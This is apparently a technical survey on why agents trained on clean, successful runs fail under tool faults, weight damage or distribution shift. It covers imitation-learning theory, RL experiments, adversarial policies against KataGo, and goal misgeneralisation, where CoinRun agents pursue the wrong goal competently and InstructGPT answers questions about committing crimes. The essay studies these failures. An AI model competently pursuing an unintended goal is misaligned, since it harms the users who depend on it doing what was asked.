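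On the humanoid, agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, fell in 81.6% of cases when they took over from a state another PPO agent had reached. The agents that had reached those states failed from them in only 3.9% of cases. SAC agents did better but still fell in 38.0% of takeovers from other SAC agents, compared with 0.9% for the agents that had reached the states. Training that protects agents against small errors in their observations helped little, and humanoid agents trained this way failed in 77.0% of takeovers from each other.

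The result depended heavily on the robot. On a four-legged robot that is hard to tip over, no failure rate exceeded about 10%. This matches the role of u in the imitation bounds, since being off the path does little harm when almost any sensible action keeps the agent upright.

Lan and colleagues also tested whether visiting only a narrow range of states causes the falls. They changed SAC training so that some episodes began from states the agent had visited earlier in training. The program chose the state with the lowest estimated return from several candidates, on the assumption that it was the least familiar. Total training stayed at three million steps.

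| Humanoid states taken from | Failure rate of the agents that produced them | SAC | SAC with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC agents | 0.9% | 38.0% | 5.8% |
| TD3 agents | 0.6% | 33.6% | 3.8% |
| PPO agents | 3.9% | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| SA-PPO agents | 0.1% | 83.8% | 25.2% |

(TD3 is another standard RL algorithm, and SA-PPO is the version of PPO with protection against observation errors.)

This is good evidence for the effect of narrowing. The agent had already been in the restart states, or similar ones, once, but ordinary training didn't return to them often enough. Restarts didn't reduce performance in normal runs. The choice of states also mattered. Picking restart states at random gave a failure rate of 19.7% on states from SAC agents, instead of 5.8%.

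More varied starting states did not always help. When the researchers took starting states from one other agent instead, failures on states from SAC agents rose to 55.7%, possibly because the learner overfitted to that agent's way of running. With states from 16 other agents, failures fell to 13.2%. Adding one narrow set of states to another may therefore not help much. Individual agents varied widely, so small differences between these averages mean little.

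Lan and colleagues found that their agents' value estimates were lower in states where the agent went on to fall than in states where it recovered, and highest on the agent's own route. This is consistent with the overestimates in Amidar, because an estimate can be lower in an unfamiliar state and still be too high. Value estimates can therefore contain some information about how unfamiliar a state is, which a developer can use to choose training states.

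All these agents had small networks that started with no knowledge of the world, so a pretrained language model may do better. How RL compares with SFT in pretrained language models is a separate empirical question.

### Exploration and new environments

If agents fail in states they haven't visited, exploring more widely in training should help. Jiang and colleagues tested this with an agent on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and receives +2 for reaching another corner four moves away and −0.04 for every other move. At test time, it starts from a corner on the opposite side of the grid. The agent uses tabular Q-learning, which doesn't generalize between similar cells, so only its coverage of the grid during training could explain the result.

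The researchers compared two ways of exploring. One occasionally takes a random action and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. The other adds a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried in the current cell. Both quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, agents trained with the bonus reliably found the best route, while those that explored at random did much worse and varied a lot between trials. For each method, the researchers picked the setting with the best test results out of ten, so a badly chosen setting doesn't explain the difference. They liken the benefit of exploration to that of DAgger, because both give the agent practice in states it would otherwise rarely see.

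The neural-network version trains several value estimates side by side and steers the agent towards actions on which they disagree, since disagreement is a sign that the agent lacks data there. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, its median test score was almost three times that of the method it built on. In Crafter, a survival game, replacing only the exploration method raised the score from 4.3% to 11.7%.

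These gains are harder to interpret than the grid result. Better exploration also helps an agent learn the training levels, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this alone can improve test scores. Crafter generates a new world for each episode, so it has no separate test of unfamiliar environments. On Procgen, two established exploration methods scored below the plain algorithm they extended. According to Jiang and colleagues, these methods also sent the agent towards random outcomes, where more data can't reduce the uncertainty.

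*Explore-Go* (2024) applies the idea of varied starting states to the same benchmark. Each training episode begins with up to 200 steps of pure exploration, and the agent then starts its task from wherever it ended up. The agent trained on 200 levels and was tested on 100 drawn from the full range, none of which it could have reached from its training levels. Random actions would have led to little variety in states in these games, so a second agent, rewarded for finding novel states, did the exploring. The researchers suspected that this second agent didn't explore very well; reaching useful off-path states can be a hard RL problem in itself.

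The grid agent could also walk to the new starting corner at any time, but an agent can't encounter a timeout by exploring if the tool never fails in training. Wider coverage also may not always help. In the "Indoor-Training Effect", agents trained without noise do better in noisy games than agents trained with it.

### Superhuman play with a gap in it

In a two-player game, an opponent can search for the states that training missed. KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, learned mostly by playing against itself, so it mainly practised positions that arise between two strong players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it wasn't good at Go in the ordinary sense. It led KataGo to form a large ring of connected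 stones, and KataGo then failed to detect that the ring was in danger of capture. Human experts learned the method and used it unaided to beat superhuman programs. The attack also worked against Go programs that the attacker hadn't trained against.

Training on the missing positions has only partly fixed the problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) reports two ways of doing this. In one, KataGo's training included hand-made positions with such rings. In the other, attacker and defender took turns training against each other over several rounds. Both gave some protection against the attacks the defender had trained on, but newly trained attackers still beat the retrained programs, mostly with other variants of the ring. A program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, was also vulnerable, so the original architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

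Go is a severe test because the attacker looks for the worst state it can find. Ordinary faults such as timeouts aren't chosen to exploit an agent's weaknesses, so the attacker's 97% win rate doesn't predict how often they will make a booking agent fail. The retraining results are more relevant because they show that training on some examples of a weakness did not remove it, even in a program that could practise for millions of games in a perfect simulator.

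### Perturbing the weights instead of the environment

A separate question is how well an agent works when its own weights change, which depends on the reward landscape over the policy's parameters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this for language-model agents in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*. They used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a text-based world of household chores. They then altered the trained network but not the environment.

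Developers make such changes in practice when they shrink models to make them cheaper to run. They may prune a model, which removes parts of the network, or quantise it, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Removing the 20% of internal channels that seemed least important cut success on WebShop from 57.0% to 2.3%, and on ALFWorld from 87.6% to 41.7%. Storing weights in 8 bits did almost no harm. With 6 bits, success fell to 45.2% on WebShop but barely changed on ALFWorld. With 4 bits, it fell to 9.6% on WebShop and 47.8% on ALFWorld.

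Plots of the success rate around the trained parameters showed sharp cliffs. To flatten them, the researchers added noise to the network during RL, with less noise in the channels that affected the result most. On WebShop, this raised success to 60.0% without damage, 12.4% after pruning and 55.7% with 6-bit weights, but it didn't help with 4-bit weights. Equal noise in all channels lowered undamaged success to 50.6% and left it at 0.3% after pruning. The study tested only one small model and didn't compare RL with SFT, so it can't show that RL made the agents fragile.

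Damage to the weights can also push an agent off its usual path. In one WebShop run with 6-bit weights, the agent found the right product and selected the colour and size, but instead of buying it, clicked the same size 12 times in a row until it ran out of steps. The environment had not changed, but the agent's own actions had led it into a state that it didn't get out of.

Still, robustness to damaged weights doesn't imply robustness to tool failures, because in an environment without timeouts, the agent's return doesn't depend on how it would respond to one.

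## The case that clean training can be enough

There are two arguments that clean training can be enough. The first is that an agent that copies the expert accurately enough will seldom make mistakes that take it into unfamiliar situations, so it has little need to practise recovering from them. The second is that if it does reach an unfamiliar situation, what it learned from the clean trajectories, or before agent training, may still help. Most of the evidence for these arguments comes from research that didn't study tool failures, so the results don't always extend to perturbation.

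### Cloning without a penalty for long tasks

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that mistakes in behaviour cloning don't inevitably become far more damaging as tasks get longer, even though the quadratic bound suggests they do. Their analysis uses the logarithmic loss, the loss L that SFT minimises.

Suppose the total reward of a run always lies between 0 and R, and let J(π) be the expected return, so that higher is better. For an expert π* that always picks the same action in the same state, and any learner π̂, they prove

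J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R × D².

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))², where P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities that the learner and the expert produce the run τ. It ranges from 0, when the two policies produce every run equally often, to 2, when they have no runs in common. The number of steps T does not appear in the bound.

The proof counts runs that contain a mistake instead of counting mistakes. Let p be the chance that, somewhere in a run by the expert, the learner would have picked a different action. The learner's run and the expert's are identical until the first disagreement, so p is also the chance that the learner's run contains a disagreement. An error measured on the expert's states, which the demonstrations cover, therefore carries over to the learner's runs without growing. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, so the shortfall is at most R × p, and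 p is at most 4D².

Suppose one booking in a thousand involves an unusual type of fare, and the learner gets all 100 steps of such a booking wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate per step is ε = 0.001. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the quadratic bound T²ε allows a loss of 10 out of 100. But only one run in a thousand goes wrong, so the loss is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The loss is this far below the quadratic bound because the mistakes cluster in a few runs. If an agent makes independent mistakes at 1% of steps, 63% of its 100-step runs contain at least one, so a bound based on the share of runs with mistakes improves on the quadratic bound much less.

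More demonstrations make p smaller. If the learner picks its policy from a finite set Π that contains the expert, and trains on n expert runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 140/n, so about 14,000 demonstrations bring the shortfall down to 0.01, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000. This simple count of policies is useless for a large network, because a model with 1.5 billion 16-bit parameters has a log|Π| of about 17 billion. Finer measures of complexity exist, but for language models the theorem is more useful as evidence that long tasks need not be a problem in themselves than as a guide to how much data is enough.

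Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction. They trained expert networks, recorded runs of various lengths, and trained new networks to copy them. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, the shortfall stayed about the same or fell slightly as the runs got longer. The result was less clear on a language task, closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex expert.

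### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that the policy class contains the expert. The experiments met it by design, because each learner had the same architecture as its expert. In practice it can fail, such as when a small model copies a large one, or when a human expert checks a calendar that isn't in the record. The learner then still disagrees with the expert at some steps, however much data the developer collects. If the best available policy differs from the expert at a fraction ε′ of steps, the guarantee for cloning with a loss that counts wrong actions gains a term of R × T × ε′, which Foster and colleagues note is tight in general. The log-loss guarantee remains independent of T only if the mismatch is small by a stricter measure that compares whole runs.

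The shortfall also depends on R, the limit on total reward. A booking agent that earns a single reward of 1 at the end has an R of 1, so its shortfall doesn't grow with the length of the task. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than T².

The bound also requires that log|Π| not grow with the task length T. This is reasonable for a transformer, which uses the same weights at every step. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic growth returns. The lower bounds of Rajaraman and colleagues concern such policies, so the two sets of results are compatible.

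Language models usually sample their outputs, so a deterministic expert is a less natural assumption for them. When the expert's actions vary at random, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so making it ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many demonstrations. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, the shortfall still doesn't depend on the task's length.

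Under these assumptions, DAgger loses much of its theoretical advantage. Foster and colleagues prove that no method, even one that can query the expert, improves on log-loss cloning across all policy classes, including in tasks where mistakes are easy to repair. But they also construct two-step tasks in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule but the right response to a poor first action is simple. DAgger can learn the correction from a few episodes without learning to copy the first action. A learner with only recorded runs must learn the complicated rule, which can take arbitrarily many demonstrations. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it gives a plausible reason to teach recovery. Repairing a bad search for flights may be easier to learn than an expert's way of searching.

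None of this covers a change in the environment, because the chance p refers to the environment in which the expert recorded its runs. In the earlier ten-step example, the agent copies its expert perfectly while the tool works, so p is zero and the guarantee holds. Its success rate still falls to 46% once the tool fails at one step in ten. The guarantee depends on the agent staying on the expert's path, and the theorem's proof allows for the agent losing the whole reward as soon as it leaves that path.

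### When actions are continuous

A learner that chooses from a fixed list of actions can match an expert exactly, but it can't expect to when the action is a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth rule to within about 1/n from n examples and still almost never produce the exact value. If any difference counts as a disagreement, nearly every run contains one, and the bound R × p guarantees nothing. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can grow along the run.

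They go on to prove that small errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look forgiving. In these systems the effect of a push dies away exponentially fast, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. The expert's own rule is smooth and deterministic. A learner can reach a small error εₙ on the expert's states, but in the worst case its error in use is at least of order

1.05ᵀ × εₙ,

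up to a fixed ceiling. The factor is about 130 for a task of 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. More clean demonstrations reduce εₙ but leave the factor as it is.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's steering keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify the system. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. If a learner does imitate the expert, then in one of the systems each of its corrections enlarges the error instead of reducing it. The result applies to any algorithm that learns only from the expert's runs, including RL on recorded data with known rewards, as long as the learned policy is smooth, has no memory, and adds either no random noise or noise that doesn't depend on the state.

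More complex policies can avoid this result. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, errors grew quickly under ordinary cloning and more slowly under a diffusion policy, which builds each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. But sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settled by itself. If a system is unstable without steering, errors can grow exponentially under every method that learns from expert runs alone.

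The expert's data can also solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids most of the growth in error if the expert's steering keeps the system stable and the expert's runs are spread out enough around the usual route. The demonstrations can all be successful, as long as they vary enough to show how the expert corrects small deviations.

This reply matters more for robots and vehicles than for a booking agent. Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, and Simchowitz and colleagues accept that errors grow at most polynomially when actions are discrete. Some continuous tasks also avoid the worst case, such as controlling the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments.

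### Easy, Goldilocks and hard problems

Practitioners have often found that cloning works well despite the quadratic bound. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* by sorting problems according to whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states that the learner will reach. They measure this overlap with C, the largest ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's for any one state. If the learner reaches the state "wrong date entered" five times as often as the expert, C is at least 5. If only the learner ever reaches it, C is infinite.

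| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Enough demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert to label the learner's own states |

In the Goldilocks regime, plain cloning does worse than the expert by at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε, where u is again the most damage that one wrong action can do if the expert then takes over. For T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 2 and C = 5, the bound is 10 instead of 100. To reduce this gap, Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator to see which states it visits, then giving demonstrations from those states more weight. If the learner enters wrong dates five times as often as the expert, the expert's few corrections of wrong dates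 count five times as much in training. With accurate weights, the gap grows only in proportion to T, without further queries to the expert. Reweighting can't supply corrections in the hard regime, where the demonstrations contain none.

They also tested plain cloning on seven common control benchmarks, using 25 expert runs for each. On the pole-balancing task CartPole, it matched the expert's perfect score of 500. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487, and on Walker2d 5,349 against 5,496. The weakest result was on the four-legged Ant, with 3,353 against 4,186, although scores there varied widely. Earlier researchers had reported that cloning did badly, but Spencer and colleagues got reasonable results by repeating the experiments with better optimisation and different model classes.

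They still consider compounding error a real problem. They argue that these benchmarks fall in the easy regime and don't reproduce a failure that engineers repeatedly see in self-driving cars. A car that takes its own last action as an input can learn that braking is nearly always followed by more braking. If it brakes once by mistake, it becomes more likely to brake again, and it stays where it is. A language-model agent also reads its own earlier actions. Good results on the standard benchmarks therefore show that clean demonstrations can be enough for some tasks, but not that agent tasks are among them.

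Success-filtered runs usually contain some mistakes and repairs, which may be enough for the Goldilocks regime. Mistake-free runs contain none, so training on them depends on the learner copying the expert almost perfectly. Neither kind of clean data covers a timeout that never occurred in training.

### Agents that did better without noise

Training may not always need to resemble use. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found many cases where agents trained in a quiet environment did at least as well as agents trained in a noisy one when both were tested with noise. They compare this to a tennis player who learns the basic strokes indoors before playing in the wind.

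They built 60 variants of three Atari games on small grids (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout). For the noisy variants, they listed every state the game could reach, calculated the probability of each move between states, and added random noise to these probabilities, so that moves the normal rules forbid occasionally happened. Other variants changed the game more meaningfully, for example by letting Pac-Man's ghosts teleport.

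Each comparison tested two groups of agents in the same altered game. One group had trained in that game, and the other had trained in a different version, usually the game without noise. Most of the agents used tabular Q-learning or SARSA, a similar method that updates its estimates with the action the agent actually takes next. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents. The agents trained without noise scored higher in many variants, at both low and high noise. The pattern also appeared with deep Q-networks, though only in a supplementary test on Pac-Man.

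The quiet-trained agents did not always win. To find out why, Bono and colleagues counted the state-action pairs that only one of the two groups had tried. Where the quiet-trained agents did as well or better, both groups had tried nearly the same pairs. Where they lost, the groups' exploration differed more, and the quiet-trained agents had missed pairs that the noise-trained agents had tried. The difference was statistically significant in both Pac-Man and Pong. The paper also reports correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between this difference in exploration and the quiet-trained agents' advantage. As the paper defines these measures, positive correlations would mean that the quiet-trained agents did better when exploration differed more, which contradicts the group comparison. A reversed sign in the definition seems the most likely explanation, but the discrepancy makes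 the evidence that exploration explains the results less secure.

On this explanation, an agent's performance under perturbation depends on which states it visited in training, and clean training matters only because it affects which states those are. Clean training is enough if the agent visits the states it will need later. The agent may even learn faster this way because the results of each action are more consistent. But with unlimited practice, agents that train under the test conditions should do at least as well.

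The result supports training in clean environments, which is different from training on clean trajectories. The agents in the quiet games still ran into ghosts, missed the ball and took exploratory actions, so they learned from plenty of failures. The noise also differed from a tool failure. It added unexpected jumps between states that the ordinary game already contained, so an agent trained in the quiet game could have practised in all of them. A first timeout puts the booking agent in a new state.

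### Removing errors from reinforcement learning

*CLEANER* goes further and removes many of the agent's own errors from what it learns. The agents solve mathematics, science and programming problems by writing Python code and running it. In ordinary RL, a run that ends with the right answer earns a reward for all its steps, including code that crashed along the way. The method, called Similarity-Aware Adaptive Rollback, rewrites such runs before the policy update:

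1. When a piece of code fails, the agent sees the error message and gets up to three attempts to correct the code.
2. If a correction runs, the program compares it with the failed code and gives the pair a similarity score.
3. If the score is at least 0.5, the program keeps the agent's original reasoning and swaps in the corrected code. If the score is lower, it replaces the reasoning as well.
4. The program deletes the failed attempt and the error message, recalculates the probability of the corrected code given the cleaned history, and trains on the result.

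The policy thus learns from a run in which the first attempt appears to have worked. The researchers compared this method with ordinary RL on a 4-billion-parameter model, using the same settings for both. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on two years of AIME (an American mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

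| Test | Ordinary RL | CLEANER, rollback on during testing | CLEANER, rollback off during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.7 | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 59.4 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| GPQA | 56.9 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 26.6 |

The headline results come from tests with rollback on, so the agent also had its errors removed during scoring. The last column shows results with rollback off, which better measure what the policy learned. Most of the gain remains, except on version 6 of the programming test, where it was already tiny. The comparison also depends on the learning rate. At half the rate, ordinary RL reached 63.3% on AIME 2025, 1.3 points below CLEANER with rollback off, but it was still 5.2 points behind on AIME 2024. With rollback on, a model with 7 billion parameters improved by about four points on the mathematics and science tests.

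These results are good evidence that training on an agent's errors can slow it down. They fit the arithmetic of the 100-step task, where a lower error rate greatly reduced the time off the path even for an agent that never recovers. But no test in *CLEANER* injects a tool failure, and the researchers chose their Python interpreter for its stability under heavy use. An agent doesn't reduce the number of timeouts it meets by making fewer errors of its own.

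Cleaning every run also seems to have a drawback. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers cleaned only 70% of the runs to preserve its ability to debug. In another experiment, they used the deleted code as examples of what to avoid. This made the model slightly better at repairing individual pieces of code, but it didn't raise overall success and later made training collapse. Rollback works only if the agent can already fix its code after reading an error message, a skill that the cleaned runs no longer demonstrate.

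### What pretraining may already supply

A language model can have such skills before its agent training starts. Its pretraining text is likely to include forum threads about failed requests, manuals that recommend waiting before a retry, code that handles timeouts, and accounts of how people corrected a wrong booking. Defenders of clean training can therefore argue that coverage should be judged across all of the model's training data. On this view, clean fine-tuning only has to teach the model the tool format and the usual course of the task, and the model can draw on its pretraining when something goes wrong.

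The strongest theoretical results against relying on clean training concern learners with no prior knowledge of what to do in an unseen state, but a pretrained model may already strongly prefer to retry after a timeout. Clean runs contain no examples of bad responses to timeouts, so training on them does not directly teach the model to abandon that preference.

However, the preference has to be strong. In the ten-step task with an unreliable tool, an agent that recovers from nine failures in ten completes 90% of its runs, but over 50 steps it would complete only about 60%. A model that usually recovers from failures can therefore still show a large robustness gap on long tasks.

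Fine-tuning might also weaken the preference as a side effect, if the model learns to expect a confirmation number after every booking call. *CLEANER* argues for clean runs in RL, but it also says that agents trained only on successful demonstrations often copy surface patterns and cope poorly with unreliable tools. Clean fine-tuning doesn't always erode recovery, though, since the recovery score in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* rose slightly after training on successful runs alone.

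If pretraining supplies most of the skill of recovering from faults, a model should handle common faults before any agent training, and about as well after clean fine-tuning. Timeouts should do less harm than an undocumented quirk of one airline's booking system, because people often write about timeouts. The most direct test is to run the same model on the same faults before and after clean training, since two different models may also differ in their pretraining data.

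## The case that training also leaves the goal undetermined

The remaining view of these failures is that clean training leaves open both how the agent copes with faults and what it is trying to achieve, because many goals fit the same successful runs. An agent that has learned the wrong goal may pursue it competently once conditions change. For example, it may know how to retry after a timeout and still book the wrong flight. The argument builds on the general theory of distribution shift, which concerns how much can be inferred from training data about performance elsewhere.

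### Correcting for a shift

The mildest kind of shift is covariate shift, in which inputs appear with different frequencies in training and in use, but the right response to each input stays the same. Suppose timeouts make up one history in a thousand in training and one in ten in use. A developer can correct for this by weighting each training example x by

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x),

so that each timeout counts 100 times and each ordinary history about 0.9 times. If ℓ(x) is the agent's loss on x, the weighted average over the training distribution equals the average loss in use:

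Σₓ p_train(x) w(x) ℓ(x) = Σₓ p_use(x) ℓ(x).

This weighting works only if p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_use(x) is. If timeouts never occur in training, there are no timeout examples to weight. An agent that handles every ordinary history correctly and every timeout wrongly then has a loss of 0.1 in use, but the weighted estimate is 0. Timeouts that are very rare in training cause a milder problem. If about ten of 10,000 training histories contain timeouts, those ten carry a tenth of the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on them.

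The method also assumes that the right response to a given request hasn't changed. Mohri lists this condition for sample bias correction in lecture slides on domain adaptation, which means learning from one distribution for use on another. If the airline starts charging for changes that used to be free, the right answer to the same request is different, and no weighting of old examples will produce it.

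A bound by Ben-David and colleagues covers shifts of both kinds. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, states a version for classifiers. Let R_train and R_use be error rates in training and in use, f_train(x) and f_use(x) the right labels, and ĥ the classifier learned from n training examples, chosen from a class H. With high probability,

R_use(ĥ) ≤ min_{h∈H} R_train(h) + 2C√(VC(H)/n) + E_{x∼p_train} |f_train(x) − f_use(x)| + d_TV(p_train, p_use).

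The first term is the lowest error rate any classifier in H could reach on the training distribution. The second accounts for the error added by learning from a limited sample, where VC(H) measures how flexible the class is and C is a constant. The third is the average difference between the right labels in training and in use. The fourth is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one event.

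Collecting more clean data shrinks only the sampling term in the bound. If timeouts make up a tenth of the histories in use and none of those in training, the total variation distance d_TV between the two distributions is at least 0.1, however many clean runs the developer collects. The bound therefore allows the classifier to get every timeout wrong, but it is only an upper limit, and the actual error may be lower.

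The developer usually can't work out the last two terms in advance. Comparing the labels requires knowing the correct responses under the conditions of use. Total variation is also hard to estimate from samples, so another version of the bound counts only differences that the classifiers in H could detect. The developer can estimate these differences from unlabelled examples, but some of the examples must come from the conditions of use.

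### Many rules that fit the same runs

These results limit how often a model errs in use, but not what it does when it errs. Suppose the cheapest flight is listed first in every training run. Held-out runs from the same source will also list it first, so an agent that books the cheapest flight and one that books the first flight listed will make the same bookings. If the airline then shuffles its lists of ten flights, the agent that books the first one will get the cheapest only a tenth of the time.

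*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) relates this problem to what D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification. A deep network can learn many patterns that explain its training data equally well, so models with equal scores on held-out data can behave differently under a stress test. Developers may have to supply more information to single out the pattern they want.

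Still, a model that does better under familiar conditions often does better under new ones too. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found an example in *RoboReward* with reward models that score robot videos. They measured the accuracy of several versions of a model on held-out runs, then used each version to train robot policies in simulation, where the policies could produce runs unlike the recorded ones. The more accurate versions led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. However, most of the versions were snapshots from different stages of training, so they probably differed in general quality. Such a correlation helps less in choosing between models that reach the same score by different rules.

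### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. At test time, the researchers put it in a random reachable place.

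The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead show a failure of capability.

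The program varied the layout and obstacles of the training levels to encourage agents to generalise. This variety helped the agents cope with new obstacles, but it gave them no reason to prefer the coin to the wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much less common, and randomising more levels reduced it further. Even agents trained without random placement missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so they hadn't learned to ignore it completely.

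In a maze game, a little variety was less effective. Agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position during training, within a region around the corner. Test results improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A few examples that clearly contradict the wrong goal may therefore correct it better than many that nearly agree with it, although the two games differ in other ways.

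Agents can learn a wrong goal even if it doesn't perfectly match the right one in training. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless.

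Langosco and colleagues also examined the value function that PPO trains alongside the policy. Across 950 images from CoinRun, it gave much higher values at the end of the level, whereas the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, agents that reached it went through all 114 times, even though the estimated value was highest just before the wall. The value function had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to keep moving right. Predicting the policy's behaviour from the value estimates would therefore have given the wrong answer.

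### Rare counterexamples and better skills

The CoinRun result with 2% of levels suggests that training can determine which goal an agent learns if it includes situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different actions. Whether training makes full use of those situations depends partly on what it optimises.

Domain randomisation, which trains an agent on many random variations of an environment, usually maximises average return. If the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, an agent that ignores it loses at most about 1% of the average return, so training that gets within 1% of the best average could leave this behaviour in place. Training can instead minimise the worst regret, where regret is the best achievable return in an environment minus the agent's return. An agent that misses the coin has a large regret in the levels that reveal its wrong goal, however rare they are.

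*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced wrong goals. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy predicted by the theory. These methods still need some environments with the coin elsewhere, because if the coin never moves, an agent that always runs right has no regret to reduce.

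Training for recovery can also make an agent better at pursuing a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a model of how its environment responds and an estimate of the reward. Improving the environment model would normally make the policy less likely to fail through incompetence, but if the reward estimate is systematically biased, it also makes the policy better at reaching the wrong end. Similarly, training on simulated timeouts could make a booking agent that has learned to book the first flight on the list do so more reliably.

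CoinRun is an imperfect guide to language-model agents because its agents had no pretraining and no instructions, so they could infer the goal only from rewards. A booking agent asked for the cheapest flight has already learned from other text what "cheapest" means, which should favour the right goal. The evidence from language models in this line of work is also weaker. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, competently answered questions that its developers didn't intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem* reports a conjecture that the cause was goal misgeneralisation rather than a badly specified reward. Visual reward models offer a more direct test of whether an instruction is enough, because they also receive instructions.

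### Reward models that have seen only successes

In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agents that learned the wrong goal scored poorly on it. A faulty reward model causes a different problem, since an agent can score well on it by doing the wrong thing. If developers fit a reward model only to successful demonstrations, they have no data to constrain the rewards it assigns off the success path.

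Robotics developers often lack a reward that a program can compute, so they train a model to score videos of a robot against an instruction. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a common way to label successful demonstrations, in which frame t of a run with T frames gets a progress score of t/T. A model could fit these labels by judging either how close the robot is to finishing the task or how much time has passed. A robot that fumbles until the end of the recording would get a low score under the first rule and a high one under the second, but successful runs alone do not favor the first rule.

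Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured the effect of adding failures by training three versions of their reward model on simulated robot tasks and testing them on tasks not included in training. Two versions learned from 1,709 successful demonstrations. One learned only progress scores, while the other also learned to choose the better of two videos, with rewound videos and videos paired with mismatched instructions as the worse examples. The third also learned from 1,929 failed runs.

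| Training | Correlation of score with time in successful runs | Agreement with the true ranking of runs (Kendall τ) | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Successes, progress and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Successes and failures, progress and comparisons | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

On successful runs, the model trained only on progress looks almost as good as the one trained with failures, but it is worse at telling failures from successes. Adding the failed runs also more than doubled the amount of data, which may account for some of the improvement. A larger comparison tested on newly recorded videos showed the same pattern, with gaps between successes and failures of 0.08, 0.24 and 0.32 for the corresponding versions. In two simulated tasks, policies also learned fastest from the reward model trained with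 failures.

Lee and colleagues observe that data consisting mostly of successes are useful for behaviour cloning but poorly suited to reward models, which must recognise failure and partial progress. They made failures out of successful videos by changing the instruction so it no longer matched the video, or by cutting the video short. A model trained with these examples had an average error of 0.845 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.450 for a model trained without them.

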